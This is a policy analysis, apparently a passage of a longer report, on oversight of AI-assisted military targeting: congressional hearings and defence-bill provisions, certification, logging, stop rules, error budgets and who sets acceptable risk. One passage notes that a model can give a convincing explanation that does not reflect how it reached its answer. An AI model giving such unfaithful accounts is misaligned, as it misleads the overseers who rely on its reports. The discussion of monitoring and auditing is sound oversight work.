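On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission took up the same problem at a hearing in Washington, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The commission is a bipartisan House body that can hold hearings but cannot advance bills. Witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two other institutions told members that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

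The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December. The House published the text as the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Negotiators may have changed or dropped provisions from either chamber's version. Section 212 covers the test office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports. Better access to those reports would help outsiders, but the reports can't include results from tests that were never run.

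Section 6602 of the annual defence bill more directly requires the heads of American intelligence agencies to "track and evaluate performance" of the AI they buy or build, including its efficacy and safety, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions*. This could cover part of Maven, since an intelligence agency is responsible for its imagery analysis. It would not obviously cover how a combatant command uses the results, which is the stage at which reviewers catch or miss errors.

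### Proposals for stronger rules

CSET proposes a continuous certification cycle in which units using decision support must regularly show that they can operate it safely. People involved in lethal operations would take an exam to qualify for their role, and units would share performance figures with testers and data scientists. Responsible-AI officers would report incidents to a higher authority, much as safety officers already report mishaps.

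Certification would be a good time to measure what share of planted errors reviewers catch, because the whole unit would be working together with its own software. But CSET does not name a passing score, so a unit could pass by completing the exercise even if its reviewers missed half the errors.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose making one named person accountable for each engagement and having operators carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage. If 1,000 targets a day each received ten minutes of review at each of three stages, the work would take 500 hours a day, or about 63 people working eight-hour shifts. That is far fewer than the 2,000 people in the 2003 targeting cell, but three times the size of the team that matched the cell's output using Maven. This estimate does not show how many errors the reviewers would catch.

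They also want systems to keep logs and readable traces of their reasoning. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* goes further and proposes that governments disclose how they test and monitor such systems, and keep records that independent reviewers can use. A log of which images an officer opened would be more reliable than a model's written explanation, because a model can give a convincing explanation that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer.

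#### A pause after grave harm

In his "stop rule" commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, Brian Hudson says he wants Congress to require a pause when there is credible evidence of grave civilian harm. The military would suspend the system in comparable missions, independent reviewers would examine the data and approvals, and the Pentagon would publicly explain the system's role. The Red Cross has similarly advised armies to re-test or suspend AI systems when concerns emerge about their reliability or legality.

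The rule would have forced a review of the databases and approvals after Minab. Instead, the Pentagon kept expanding Maven while it investigated. However, the rule would respond only to harm that someone discovered. An army might then have a reason not to look very hard, and an enemy would have a reason to fake a massacre or put families beside a depot. The rule would need a quick way to test the evidence and another method of targeting during the pause.

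Hudson borrows the idea of an error budget from software engineering. Under such a budget, a company stops releasing new features once failures exceed an agreed level. This may be more useful than a pause after a disaster, because regular audits could trigger a halt before the errors had killed enough people to make the news.

#### Who should set the limit

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that elected representatives and regulators should decide how much risk is acceptable, with advice from experts. They draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found nuclear risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, technologists should estimate the risks and leave the decision to others. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about one death a year per 10,000 people, similar to the risks people accept in daily life.

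The proposal to have the public set limits on risk addresses a conflict of interest, because a company that sells a model would profit from a lenient limit. It is harder to apply to war than to a power station. People who live near a reactor can vote and may use its electricity, but a family living beside an enemy depot has no vote in the attacking country and gets no comparable benefit. A legislature might accept higher risks to foreigners, especially after its own soldiers had died. Public limits would be more legitimate than a supplier's, but not necessarily stricter.

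Public control need not mean publishing the figures, since a congressional committee with security clearance could approve the limits and receive the audits.

### Speed and measurement

One argument against requiring measurement before deployment is that waiting also kills people. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), which argues for stronger policy on AI weapons, concedes that there is a serious case for military autonomy because no human team can process information at the scale and speed of these systems. If better software can find a launcher before it fires, people could die during a five-month trial from attacks the software would have prevented. An enemy who skips the trial may also gain an advantage that no later audit can undo.

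In a hypothetical example, a headquarters makes 1,000 targeting decisions a month by hand, and 20 of them lead to wrongful strikes. If new software would reduce that number to 10, testing it for five months before use means 50 wrongful strikes that the software would have prevented. But if the software would raise the number to 40, using it untested adds 20 wrongful strikes a month until somebody notices.

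If an army takes five months to notice that the software is worse, immediate use causes fewer wrongful strikes on average as long as the chance that it is worse is below one in three. If noticing takes two years, the chance must be below about 9 per cent. The argument for speed is therefore strongest when an army can discover its mistakes quickly, which requires counting them. It gives a reason to avoid long trials before use, but no reason to avoid auditing a sample during use.

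#### The comparison with people

Supporters of AI can also point out that nobody measured human targeting well. The research organisation CNA analysed more than 2,000 cases of civilian harm from the past 20 years of military operations and found that each involved at least one of 12 pathways to harm. The analysis helps show how people cause harm, and CNA thinks AI could prevent some of it, for example by warning that civilians have just entered an area. But like an accident inquiry, the analysis covers only cases where harm occurred. It therefore cannot give a human error rate, and demanding one from software alone looks like a double standard.

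The best reply is to measure both. An army could give the same hidden targets to a team with the software and a team without it, and adopt the software if it did better. Slotkin's bill uses human performance as a standard in this way. Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a safety threshold because AI fails differently and less predictably than people do. They also note that developers of self-driving cars have used misleading comparisons with human drivers to excuse unreliable software.

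Comparing an automated system with humans is still useful for choosing between two available methods, but it doesn't account for how many more strikes are carried out. The number of strikes grew tenfold on the first day of the war with Iran.

#### The cost of distrust

Soldiers who hear constant warnings about automation bias may become too cautious and reject correct advice, such as an alert about an incoming missile. Algorithm aversion may well be common among them. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI in targeting "begs for legislative oversight", but he also worried about controls that constrain it unnecessarily.

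Good results from measuring a system's risks would give officers a reason to rely on it more. West Point cadets responded even to a description of extensive testing, so real tests might reduce aversion to the system as well as bias toward it.

#### Errors and military advantage

Some critics of the Pentagon's approach argue that protecting civilians makes military operations more effective and more legitimate, according to CERL, an ethics and law centre at the University of Pennsylvania. This is plausible when a missile hits an empty shed instead of a launcher, because the missile is gone and the launcher survives. It is less certain when a commander must choose between making a slow check and striking a target that is about to fire, and nobody has shown that protecting civilians and winning always coincide.

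Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, accepts that Western armies cannot keep their present form of human oversight at machine speed. He wants armies to redesign that oversight and allied governments to agree now on which judgements should remain human. British doctrine assigns two of these judgements to different advisers. A legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise, since even a lawful strike can divide a coalition or turn a community against the attacker.

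No audit can give an error rate for that second judgement, because experts may still disagree about it years later. But auditors can check whether a building was a school. An army that measured its software on such factual questions could safely speed up the parts that performed well and leave more time for decisions that can't be checked this way.

Bender expects the hard part will be loosening restrictions in time as AI improves. Without records of errors and which ones the checks caught, commanders would have to guess when a check had become unnecessary. For Lavender, a second sample could have shown whether the reported accuracy still held at lower scores.
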